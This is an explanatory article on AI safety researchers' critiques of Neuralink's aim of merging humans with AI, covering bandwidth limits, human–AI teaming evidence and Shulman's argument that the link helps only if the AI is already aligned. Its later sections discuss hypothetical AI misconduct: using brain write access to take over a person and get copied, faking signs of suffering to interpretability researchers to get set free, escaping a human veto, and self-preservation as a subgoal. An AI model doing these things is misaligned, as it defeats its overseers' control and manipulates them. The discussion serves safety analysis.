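# Critiques by AI safety researchers of Neuralink's plan to merge humans with AI

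## Musk's case for merging with AI, and what Neuralink has built

Neuralink is an American company that develops brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that connect the brain to a computer to record brain activity, stimulate the brain, or both. Elon Musk, who also runs Tesla and SpaceX, founded it in 2016. Its first users are people with paralysis, who operate computers through the implant. But Musk has given a second reason for the company from the start. He expects AI systems to become far more intelligent than people, and he argues that people will fare better if their brains have a fast link to those systems.

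Many AI safety researchers reject this second reason, though some of them defend narrower uses of brain implants. Much of the dispute took place on the forums of two overlapping communities: the rationalists, who gathered around the website LessWrong, and the effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways of doing good. The arguments range from detailed essays to comments a few lines long.

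Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Merging means joining a person and an AI system so closely that they act as one agent. Advocates of merging seldom define it more precisely, and critics fault them for this.

### The argument

Musk's case rests on his forecast that AI will overtake human intelligence and that nobody will stop the work that leads there. The fullest statement of his case is probably Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 essay in which the blogger Tim Urban drew on conversations with Musk. In 2015 Musk had told Urban that people should not build superintelligent AI at all. By 2017 he had concluded that his warnings had no effect and that he would have to help develop it well. His main fears were that a small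 group could monopolise the power of AI or that AI could slip out of human control. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humanity in about five years, according to *Elon Musk*, an article on the interview in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava.

Musk next argues that people have already begun to extend themselves with machines. In a 2016 interview with Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, he described email, phones and applications as a "digital tertiary self" that makes people "effectively superhuman" (transcript in Y Combinator's *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*). In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman "you're actually already a cyborg", with a "tertiary compute layer" of computers and software (quoted in Muskwiki's *Merging with AI*).

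What holds this arrangement back, on Musk's account, is bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second. Output is the worse half of the problem: someone with a phone takes in a full screen at a glance and answers with two slow thumbs. Musk has attached several numbers to this:

- In 2017 he set a person typing at about 10 bits per second against a computer at a trillion, a comparison that Teslarati, a news site that follows his companies, reported. Linux Pro Magazine's *Bread and Relevance* places the speech in Dubai.
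- In the 2024 Fridman interview he put human output at under one bit per second, averaged over a whole day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so he was claiming that a person puts out fewer than 86,400 bits between one midnight and the next, sleep included.
- In September 2026 he told China's state broadcaster CCTV that people peak at about 100 bits per second. The Chinese business site's report, 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), also has him comparing an AI that talks to a person with a person who talks to a tree.

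The three human figures differ because one is a typing rate, one a daily average and one a peak. The choice hardly matters to the argument, since even at the highest figure a person is ten billion times slower than the machine.

Musk told Urban that a fast enough link would make people safer by making the AI part of them. He argued that if people are too slow to communicate with, the AI will act independently of them, and that the more separate it is, the more likely it is to turn on them.

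Musk relies on an analogy with the brain. In the simplified picture he shares with Urban, the brain has two layers. The limbic system produces hunger, fear and other urges, and the cortex reasons and plans. Both feel like the self, so someone who needs food says "I'm hungry" rather than attributing the hunger to their limbic system. Musk wants to add a digital tertiary layer, an AI system customised for its owner, running in the cloud and connected to the brain by an electrode array. He expects this layer to relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. When the AI solved a problem, the owner would experience solving it, and when the AI objected to a plan, the owner would experience second thoughts. Human will would then steer the AI because the AI would be part of the person.

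In the Wait But Why essay, Urban describes grasping the idea one night, losing it the next day when he tried to explain it to a friend, and going back and forth ever since. The analogy gives Musk's case less support than it needs, because two layers can feel like one self and still conflict. Urban's own example is a person whose limbic urge to put off work conflicts with the cortex's intention to do it.

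Musk also argues that merging with AI would spread power more widely. He told Urban that it would be fine if everyone came from Krypton, but a single Superman with Hitler's character would be a problem. If billions of people each had an AI extension, they could check one another, and no government or company could hold the power alone. In an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he called this "a sort of democratization of intelligence". This argument depends more on wide access to AI than on any implant. Musk had co-founded OpenAI with much the same aim, as a non-profit laboratory that would publish its advances for anyone to use.

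Musk also told Urban that digital superintelligence should not get too far ahead of a merged brain-computer interface. He passed over genetic enhancement as too slow, because a person takes twenty years to grow up.

### How much Musk claims for it

Musk's statements about whether an implant would solve the problem of AI risk vary, and most stop short of promising that it would, though critics sometimes respond as if he had promised it. When he first proposed a "neural lace" at the Code Conference in 2016, he presented it as a tentative idea for reducing the risk (Digital Trends, 2016). In Dubai in 2017, he said that a high-bandwidth interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how to keep a superintelligence under human control, and the usefulness problem is what people would still be good for once it existed.

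Urban objected that even with an interface to the whole brain, a person would still think far more slowly than a computer. Musk replied that raising bandwidth by orders of magnitude would make things better and was the right direction to go in. He added, "Does it solve all problems? No." By Musk's own figures, a link a thousand times faster than typing would carry 10,000 bits per second, still a hundred million times slower than the trillion he cites. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had doubted the value of a faster link as early as 2014, before Neuralink existed.

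At other times Musk has been bolder. In 2020 he gave "If you can't beat em, join em" as Neuralink's mission statement. In an undated remark that Teslarati quotes, he said people could probably go on living in symbiosis with machines indefinitely if engineers solved the bandwidth problem. Journalists tend to report the bold version. In her January 2026 Bloomberg column, *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, Parmy Olson wrote that Musk presented a planned increase in production as a way for humans to keep pace with superintelligent systems that might go awry. 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), another Chinese report on the CCTV interview, describes the plan as a way to eliminate AI's danger to society. But it attributes a milder claim to Musk himself, that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve the alignment between people and machines.

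Musk introduced this version of the argument by supposing that the AI was already friendly and willing to serve people, and said that communication would be too slow even then. On this account, a faster link helps a friendly AI learn what people want. It is much less clear how the link would help with an unfriendly AI, which was the danger Musk had described to Urban.

### The "biological bootloader"

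Musk wrote on Twitter on 3 August 2014 (the date given in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*) that he hoped humans were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main operating system. Musk used the comparison differently in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he now allows that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still stresses the risks.

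This weakens the motive for acting on the claim about bandwidth, though not the claim itself. In 2017, merging was meant to prevent a superintelligence separate from humanity. If launching one can count as success, merging looks more like one option among several.

Musk makes similar points in two longer interviews. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese compilation of his October conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson, reports Musk saying that humans cannot expect to stay in control of machines a million times more capable. He expects such machines to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. For alignment, he proposes that developers train AI to seek the truth and be curious about the universe, so that it finds human civilisation worth keeping. A second compilation, also titled *马斯克最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), covers an interview that *Tablet* magazine released on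 1 December. In it Musk grants that humans may be the bootloader, but says he is on the human side and hopes for a superintelligence that looks after people.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 picture, in which human will steers AI from the inside. Musk has not withdrawn the case for merging, and he repeated its central claim to CCTV weeks before he spoke to Isaacson. But he now seems to place more of his hopes for safety in how developers train AI.

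### What the implant does today

On 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since a 2016 accident, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. In *The Merge*, a cover story for *LIFE*, Ashlee Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circular piece of skull and a robot sewed fine threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement. The implant, called the N1, is about the size of a quarter. It records brain activity through more than 1,000 electrodes spread along the threads, according to *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, a notice from the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre at a London hospital taking part in the company's British study. Software then works out the intended movement and turns it into a command for a computer.

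By November 2026 more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's trials, according to the company's announcement that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved LINK. LINK is its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study whose results can support an application to sell the device. The FDA has approved only the trial, and the implant remains investigational, as Hollie Silverman notes in *Newsweek*'s *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Participants move a cursor, type, send messages and play video games. One has moved a robotic arm, and a further trial aims to turn brain signals into speech for people who cannot talk, according to *Current Affairs*' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*.

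In all these uses the implant has read access only, meaning that it records neural activity without changing it. Neuralink's second product, Blindsight, would have write access. A camera would capture the scene, and an implant would stimulate the visual cortex so that a blind person would see points of light. On 3 December 2026 Musk said that the first human operation was close (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*; Delgado, 2026, *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk*). So far, no Neuralink device is known to have written to a human brain.

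The tertiary layer would need far more than this. Arbaugh's implant does the job of a hand on a mouse, and any AI he uses stays on the computer, as it does for other users. Vance therefore overstates what the implant does when he writes of Arbaugh having AI "fused right into his brain". In the 快科技 report, Musk accepts that present devices fall far short of the bandwidth he has in mind and serve mainly to show that the technology can work.

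The schedule has slipped too. In 2017 Musk told Urban that people without disabilities might use such a device in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027, depending on regulators and on results with disabled patients. At the end of 2026 the company is only starting the trial that could lead to approval for patients. If Musk is right that AI will surpass humanity in about five years, superintelligence is on course to arrive before the merger, the order of events he warned against.

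### Enhancement, merging and alignment aid

The idea has backers besides Musk. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario" (*Politico*, reposted by caltrek in *BCIs & Neurotechnology News and Discussions*). According to glia.ca's *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he also co-founded Merge Labs, which raised $250 million in January 2026 with OpenAI's backing to read brain activity with ultrasound.

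"Merging" covers several proposals that succeed or fail for different reasons. The philosopher Robert Long, who works on AI and the nature of minds, distinguishes three ways a brain-computer interface (BCI) might affect AI risk. The first is enhancement, in which the device improves a person's own cognitive ability, with or without an AI system attached, so that they cope better with AI. The second is merging proper, in which person and AI become a single agent. The third is using a BCI as an alignment aid, which helps developers make AI systems do what people intend, for instance by giving developers better information about what people want. Long has his own proposals in these categories.

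Musk draws on all three ideas, often without saying when he switches between them. His talk of keeping pace with AI is a claim about enhancement. The tertiary layer is a full merger. His remark to CCTV that faster communication improves alignment describes an alignment aid. Someone could accept that claim while rejecting everything he told Urban about becoming one with the machine.

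## Whether a faster link would let people keep up with AI

Critics of Musk often cite the doubts about brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on how machines might surpass human intelligence and what could follow. But Bostrom wrote the chapter two years before Neuralink existed, and he was asking whether BCIs could lead to superintelligence, not whether they would make AI safe. The pseudonymous blogger niplav raises this objection in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* against Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk who cited the chapter in 2021 as grounds for doubting that BCIs would help with alignment. niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, but the post is one of the few attempts to collect the arguments on both sides.

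The chapter bears on one part of Musk's case, because implants will not let people keep up with AI if they cannot make people much more capable.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom first points to the risks of surgery. Implanted electrodes can cause infection and bleeding, shift out of place, and impair thinking. He cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than controls on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. A severely disabled patient may reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a large benefit in return. The Parkinson's result is probably weaker evidence against Neuralink than the general surgical risks, because those electrodes stimulate structures deep in the brain, while Neuralink's N1 implant records from the cortex, near the surface.

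Bostrom then argues that enhancement is much harder than therapy. An implant that replaces a severed nerve or a damaged cochlea supplies a missing signal to a brain that can already use it. An implant for a healthy person has to add something new that the person could not get more easily by other means. He thinks eyes and hands already provide most of what people hope for from implants, since a person at a screen can search the internet and run any program without neurosurgery.

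His main example is vision. The retina sends nearly 10 million bits per second to the visual cortex, a large region specialised for extracting meaning from that stream. This figure is rough. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, trace it to recordings from guinea pig retinas, which researchers scaled up to the million or so output cells of a human eye. Even if it were off by a factor of ten, it would far exceed the 28 to 45 bits per second that readers absorb from a page. Readers understand less when they go faster than that, because they are limited by how quickly they can make sense of the words, not by how much the eye can send.

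Bostrom concludes that sending more data into the brain would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless engineers also upgraded the parts that interpret the data, which make up almost the whole brain. He argues that anyone able to build a replacement for those parts would have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of human cognitive work, and would have no reason to implant it in a person.

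In October 2014 the researcher Katja Grace led an online reading group through the chapter. In the comments on her post, *SRG 4* (2014), a participant with a doctorate in BCI research agreed with everything Bostrom had written on the subject. Others thought he had underrated modest upgrades. One wanted something like a notepad program in their head, for remembering names and where the car was parked. Another said that being able to search the web by phone, and not only at a desk, had made a significant difference to their intelligence. Both are fair points about convenience, but the phone provided its benefit without surgery.

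### Output and the speed of thought

Bostrom's figures are all for information going into the brain, but Musk complains mainly about information coming out, which is indeed slow. A member of Grace's reading group made the same point against Bostrom, arguing that typing, writing and drawing are orders of magnitude slower than vision, so BCI developers should work on output first. This is the best answer to chapter 2, because the speed of the retina has no bearing on whether hands are fast enough.

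The answer assumes, however, that people form thoughts faster than they can express them. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written with Bostrom on genetic selection for intelligence, doubted this in a 2023 forum comment. He wrote that the bottleneck seemed to be human thinking speed, not communication bandwidth, and that an AGI trying to help would understand people very well through ordinary speech. Shulman gave this as an impression, without measurements.

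In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024), two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed nearly a century of experiments and estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. They counted only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a typist presses, and ignored others, such as how hard the typist presses it. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, which is about 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

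Typists might be limited by their fingers, so Zheng and Meister also considered blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions, which separate perception from movement. Competitors study the cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so memorising one takes 65 bits. One record holder memorised a cube in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Competitors tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If their hands were the main constraint, studying it should take much less time than turning it.

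Zheng and Meister list some activities with rates other than 10 bits per second, including about 5 for memorising binary digits, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. All of these are far below the rates Musk has in mind. In a passage headed "The Musk illusion", they predict that his brain would also communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through an implant, and they remark that a telephone would work as well. They think people overestimate the richness of their inner lives because a person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and this feels like having all of them at once.

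Critics of the estimate mostly object that it leaves out movement. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told *The New York Times* (Zimmer, 2024) that the total would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. For conscious tasks, though, Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight".

Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* quantifies the same objection. Paradromics, which makes implants and so has a commercial interest in high data rates, takes 14 major joint groups, allows each 10 positions and samples them 10 times a second, which gives about 465 bits per second. That is probably too high, because the calculation treats every joint as independent, and people move their joints in coordinated patterns. Still, a paralysed person who wants to move a robotic arm gracefully,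 and not just order it to fetch a drink, may well need a fast link. But for people to keep up with an AI in science or strategy, as Musk's argument requires, they would have to reach decisions faster, and the joint calculation has no bearing on that.

A more serious gap is that every measurement comes from people using ordinary bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings could exist behind the slow behaviour, and treats how large it is as an open empirical question. The cube result is evidence against a very large stream, but memorising a cube is a narrow task.

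Jiang expects better implants to bring real gains at first, as they bypass damaged nerves, reduce errors and predict what the user is about to say. After that he expects diminishing returns. A device that reads more of the brain will also pick up words the user considered and rejected, or actions they prepared and cancelled. The user still has to decide which of these to send, and can only do that as fast as they can think.

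Existing devices are still too slow for this limit to matter. Zheng and Meister put a leading implant for decoding imagined handwriting at 1.5 bits per second, well below an expert typist's rate. Musk suggested on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Elon Musk*) that Neuralink's devices might reach a megabit per second in about five years. Even if they did, most of that capacity would go unused unless Jiang's hidden stream turned out to be enormous.

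The neurologist Mijail Serruya argues in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* that bonobos and humans have about the same input and output bandwidth, because their eyes, ears and hands are similar, but their brains are built differently. "A bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo," he writes. The comparison shows that bandwidth alone does not produce intelligence, but better tools may still help a creature that already has language. Writing, for example, made people far more capable without changing their brains.

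### What an instant link would save

How much a faster link would speed up a person's work depends on the share of that work spent on communication. Suppose, for illustration, that a task takes 60 minutes, with 10 spent reading and typing and 50 spent thinking. A link that made the reading and typing instantaneous would cut the task to 50 minutes. The person would work 1.2 times as fast (60/50), and no further improvement to the link could raise that figure.

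Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much a faster link could help. If communication takes up a fraction *f* of a person's working time, removing it entirely makes them 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. The link would have to eliminate half of the working time to double a person's speed, and nine-tenths of it to make them ten times as fast.

The example overstates the time an implant would save, because people think while they read and type, and an instant link would not remove that part of the 10 minutes. But it also assumes that people would keep working in the same way. A chess player who could get a program's evaluation of every candidate move within milliseconds would consult it far more often than one who had to type each move in. Someone whose work consists of many short exchanges with a computer could therefore gain by more than a factor of 1.2. That gain would come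 from handing more of the thinking to the machine, which makes it less clear what the person still contributes.

### The race itself

Even a large gain would help only if it lasted. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, support enhancing human intelligence for other reasons. But in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* with an unqualified no.

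Like Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares begin by pointing out that screens already carry information from the internet into the brain, and that the visual cortex is good at absorbing it. Beyond delivering data, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists do not know the "data format" in which the brain stores them. Bostrom had similarly argued that copying knowledge from one brain to another is difficult because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if biologists did begin to work out the format, AI researchers might use the half-finished results first.

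Their main argument is that human enhancement would advance too slowly to keep up with AI, because engineers can improve a machine much more freely than an animal. They compare the problem to building a cyborg horse that can keep up with a racing car. This is possible in principle, but nobody could have done it with the technology of 1908, when Ford introduced the Model T, and an inventor who had started twenty years earlier would still have lost to the car. Even if a person learned to control ten computers by thought, they add, an AI could control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

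niplav gives a more abstract version. On this view an implant offers people an advantage by a constant factor. If it makes them twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage disappears as soon as the AI becomes twice as fast or as intelligent. How long that takes depends on the size of the factor and the pace of AI progress. Suppose, again for illustration, that AI doubles in speed every year. A person who became 1.2 times faster would fall back to their old relative position in about three months, and one who became twice as fast would do so in a year. A thousandfold gain would last ten years, which might be long enough to matter.

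So the argument is only as strong as the case that the factor is small. Musk talks about increasing bandwidth by orders of magnitude, but the evidence on thinking speed suggests that little of that increase would lead to faster work.

Shulman's estimate is in the same range as the smaller figures. He wrote in 2023 that the enhancements on offer would not let people keep up with AGI for more than "a few weeks or months", because AI systems would by then be doing AI research and improving quickly, while human brains stayed much as they are. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who supported connecting brains to computers, was more optimistic. He thought in 2001 that it would let people keep up for a couple more decades. Neither forecast rests on data about enhanced people, since there are none. They differ mostly over how fast AI would improve once it had matched human ability.

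### Whether the human still adds anything

Supporters of merging can object to these comparisons because a person linked to an AI, unlike a horse competing with cars, gains whenever the AI improves. One participant in Grace's reading group argued that a person and an AI together would always be more intelligent than the AI alone, because the AI would have serious gaps that the person would fill.

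The AI researcher Hugo de Garis had argued in 2005 that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of any hybrid would be insignificant, and the result would barely differ from a pure AGI. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy discussed his argument in a 2015 survey of responses to AI risk, which a commenter quotes under niplav's post. They thought the outcome depended on how the augmentation worked. Someone might stay roughly human if the extension was built on the same principles as the brain and integrated gradually, but might not if linked to very unfamiliar software.

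Chess is the usual example of a successful partnership between people and AI. In the "freestyle" tournaments of the mid-2000s, people working with programs beat both grandmasters and programs playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, and a player who overrules the program is more likely to make its move worse than better.

Research on other tasks points the same way. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake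 hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, and together they scored 69%, lower than the AI alone. The pattern is not universal, since combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions.

Medical trials with more capable models also found little sign that doctors improved on the AI's results. In a 2025 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 92 doctors worked through decisions about patient care, some with GPT-4 and some without. GPT-4 improved the doctors' scores, but doctors using it did no better than GPT-4 alone.

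In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues found a wider gap between language models working alone and members of the public using them. Models given written descriptions of medical cases named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models about the same cases did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever other sources they liked.

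Musk could fairly cite this last study as evidence that people and AI communicate badly. Much of the failure occurred in the conversation, where participants left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from the model's suggestions. But typing speed was not the problem, and a faster link would have carried the same incomplete account because participants did not know which symptoms mattered.

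The models in these trials are well behind those of late 2026, and the gap between people and AI has since widened on many tasks. If the pattern in the meta-analysis holds, human partners should now help less often, and mainly where they know something the AI does not. People could also contribute by choosing the pair's goals, which does not require them to be faster or more intelligent than the AI. Musk gives them this role in his description of the tertiary layer, but they could keep it only if the AI followed their choices.

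## Whether a merged human would still need an aligned AI

Critics of merging argue that a brain implant would do nothing to make an AI follow its human partner's choices. Shulman put this objection most compactly, arguing that the link is unnecessary if the AI is aligned and dangerous if it is not. He made part of this argument in a parenthesis in a 2020 forum comment and the rest in a short paragraph in 2023, but never developed it at length.

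### Shulman's dilemma

In 2020 Shulman doubted that anyone could use a BCI to create an aligned AGI, because the person would already need an aligned AGI to link with. Someone who had one would not need an implant to be safe from it, and the AGI could build a link later if people still wanted one. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023), Shulman added that an advanced AGI could quickly develop whole brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular person's mind. He thought emulation would probably be far more powerful than any BCI.

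Shulman advises people not to give an AI read and write access to their brains if they do not trust it. Whether or not they trust the AI, their safety depends on aligning it, which the implant does not do.

Shulman's view had some research behind it. He said in 2020 that the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, had looked into BCIs every few years and had not found them promising enough to pursue heavily. But the institute did not publish that work, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

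Musk could reply, as he suggested to CCTV, that even a friendly AI has to find out what people want, and that a faster link would help it do so. Shulman thought speech would be enough. A respondent in the forum thread *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* goes further and denies that understanding human values is the hard part of alignment. On this view, the hard part is making an AI's thinking "aimable at all", so that it reliably pursues any goal its developers choose. Understanding a victim's wishes better would not make a con artist honest. The respondent's answer is only a few lines long but plausible, since current language models can already describe what people value in some detail.

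The dilemma is less clear-cut when the AI is aligned with someone other than its user. Musk expects the tertiary layer to run in the cloud, so a company would presumably operate it. If the AI did exactly what the company intended, the company could fairly call it aligned, but customers would have their brains connected to an AI that the company controlled. This is a problem for Musk's hope that merging would spread power widely, because an implant gives its owner no control over the servers.

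### What an unaligned AI could do with the link

Shulman did not explain what might go wrong. The fullest account comes from niplav, who starts from the common assumption that developers would at first keep a powerful AI on a computer with little access to the outside world. An AI with write access to someone's brain might take control of that person and make them copy it onto more powerful machines or get it access to factories.

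Engineers could restrict the AI to a few bits per second and one small region of the brain, but this would also make the link less useful. niplav doubts that the restriction would be safe, because brain regions are not sealed off from one another. People evolved some defences against manipulation through speech because their ancestors lived among others who tried to deceive them, but they have had no chance to evolve defences against hostile signals sent directly to their neurons.

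All this is speculation about devices that do not exist. A visual implant like Blindsight would give an AI little more influence than a screen does. The tertiary layer could give it more, because Musk wants the owner to experience the AI's solutions and objections as their own. If the merger worked as Musk describes, the owner, unlike a chatbot user, could not tell that a suspicious suggestion came from the AI.

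An AI can manipulate people without being hostile. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of social media algorithms that choose what to show users in order to maximize clicks. An algorithm can get clicks by showing people what they already like, but Russell argues that these algorithms have also learned to change people's preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. Researchers dispute how much political damage has resulted, but the incentive is clear enough, even for algorithms that can only choose which posts people see.

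niplav worries much less about read access, although it could help an AI learn about human psychology more quickly. Even then, an AI might manipulate the person supervising it through what that person sees. niplav imagines a researcher using interpretability tools, which display what is happening inside a neural network. An AI that understood both the tools and the researcher might alter its own network so that the display suggested it was suffering and should be set free. niplav notes that this could happen without any implant.

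niplav's other main argument concerns the person's power to overrule the AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan is worth 100 points to an AI if it goes ahead and nothing if its human partner vetoes it, and that the partner vetoes 30% of plans. The AI can then expect 70 points per plan. It would do better without the veto whenever getting rid of it cost fewer than 30 points. niplav concludes that merging would help only if the AI was already aligned, or if it was not the kind of system that tries to maximise a score.

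The AI could escape its human partner's veto without killing the partner, either by cutting the connection or by changing what the partner wanted. Write access to the partner's brain would make changing those wants easier, so a merged person might be easier to neutralise than a supervisor at a keyboard. The AI would have no incentive to escape the veto if it treated each veto as information about what it ought to do, but such an AI would already be largely aligned.

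### The limbic system and the meaning of "merging"

Musk's analogy with the brain is meant to answer such worries. The cortex is more intelligent than the limbic system but still serves its urges, so perhaps an AI could serve the cortex in the same way. niplav calls the comparison "leaky" because an unaligned AI, unlike the limbic system, would be a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex with goals of its own.

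This objection overlooks that in Musk's version the AI corresponds to the cortex, which is more intelligent than the limbic system. A better reason to doubt the analogy is that the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and neither can survive without the other, whereas an AI has a separate origin and could keep running after its owner died.

The cortex does not always serve the limbic system's urges. People who want to lose weight, for example, sometimes take drugs that suppress their appetite. In Musk's terms, the cortex has then used technology to quiet an inconvenient urge. An AI that served the cortex as the cortex serves the limbic system might suppress its owner's wishes in the same way.

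niplav also complains that nobody has explained what merging would involve. niplav searched the web for an account of how BCIs would help with alignment, and asked on LessWrong and on the chat server of EleutherAI, a group of AI researchers, without finding a satisfactory one. A reader then recommended Tim Urban's essay on Neuralink. niplav read it, added a discussion of it to the post and remained unconvinced, remarking that it was worrying for a whole company to rest on a vision with "no clearly articulated path to success".

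niplav therefore tried to work out what merging could mean. A person might rate possible outcomes, and the AI would pursue the ones with the highest ratings. They might follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and reject the parts they disliked. They might do the long-term planning themselves and leave only short-term tasks to the AI, or they might override its actions directly. But someone at a keyboard could probably do all of this more slowly, so niplav concludes that merging mostly amounts to faster interaction. If people have no way of interacting with an AI that makes it safe, doing the same things faster will not help much.

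The criticism that merging is undefined seems right, and it is a problem for Musk's plan because nobody can test a safety plan without knowing what it is. The claim that merging is only faster interaction is weaker. The two halves of a brain also interact, through a thick bundle of fibres, and together they normally make one person. niplav grants that a large enough increase in the quantity of interaction can change its quality. Nobody knows how much would be enough, or whether any amount would work between a human brain and a very different kind of system.

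### An AI with no goals of its own

A supporter of Musk's view could reply that the tertiary layer would have no goals that might conflict with its owner's, because the human would supply the will and the AI only the intelligence.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell answers a similar claim by Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, that AI systems would have no instinct for self-preservation unless engineers built one in. Russell replies that self-preservation would arise anyway as a subgoal, because a machine cannot achieve its objective if someone switches it off. A tertiary layer would acquire such subgoals as soon as its owner gave it any objective. Russell also argues that people cannot specify their objectives completely, so a capable machine may do serious harm while pursuing exactly what they asked for.

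Russell wrote this in 2019, before large language models became the leading kind of AI. In *Instrumental succession* (2026), Preston Estep of the Mind First Foundation argues that these models do not fit the older theory. Estep says they have no fixed final goal and instead serve the passing goals of millions of users, so that a model "contains goals as a river contains water". Estep attributes reports of models scheming to avoid shutdown to imitation of human behaviour in their training data. If Estep is right, niplav's argument about the veto applies less well to current systems, because it assumes an AI that maximises a score.

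But Estep does not think AI will stay this way. AI companies already protect their models from attack, acquire computing power for them and work to make them more capable. Russell would expect a goal-directed AI to do these things for itself. As the companies delegate more of this work to the models, Estep expects the models to take on the dispositions that go with it. One piece of evidence is that Claude's share of new code at its developer, Anthropic, rose from a few per cent before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. This shows how quickly a company can hand over its work, but not that the model has acquired any drive to protect itself.

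It may not matter much whether an AI's drive to scheme is real. An AI with write access to someone's brain could do as much damage by imitating a schemer as by scheming for its own reasons.

The reply also assumes a solution to the problem it is supposed to avoid. An AI that had no conflicting goals and reliably did what its owner intended would be an aligned AI. Developers would need to know how to build one before they could safely connect it to anyone, and by then, as Shulman argued, safety would no longer require the connection.

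### Merging on purpose

Estep nevertheless wants people to merge with AI, and thinks they have already begun. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they reason in human concepts and reflect human values. Estep therefore sees them as an early stage of a merger between biological and digital minds, which a few companies are carrying out with little thought about where it leads.

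Estep proposes that people continue the merger deliberately, as a hedge against both extinction and irrelevance. This would include spending at least as much on merging research as on more conventional approaches to AI safety, and asking AI systems to design the technology. The resulting hybrids might represent one person or a large group, and would not have to resemble biological humans.

This idea is very different from Musk's. A model trained on people's writing is not joined to any particular person, and contributing some of that writing doesn't give anyone a veto over the model. Both proposals are called merging, which supports niplav's complaint about the word.

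Shulman's dilemma also applies to Estep's version, because letting an AI design the technology that joins it to people would be reckless unless they already had good reason to trust it. Estep claims that current models are largely aligned with human values, but accepts that developers still have to choose which of those values to instil and that a hostile takeover remains possible.

Estep's paper also describes how people could lose control without any takeover. Estep compares the process to a car with two sets of controls, in which an automatic system learns from the human driver and gradually assumes more control until the driver's controls no longer work. Similarly, a merged person might approve more and more of the AI's suggestions until they no longer made decisions, even if the AI never resisted a veto.

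Russell objects to the whole idea of merging with AI for safety. He argues that if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake earlier. He thinks the mistake is building machines that pursue fixed objectives, and he would rather change how developers design AI than alter everyone who has to live with it.

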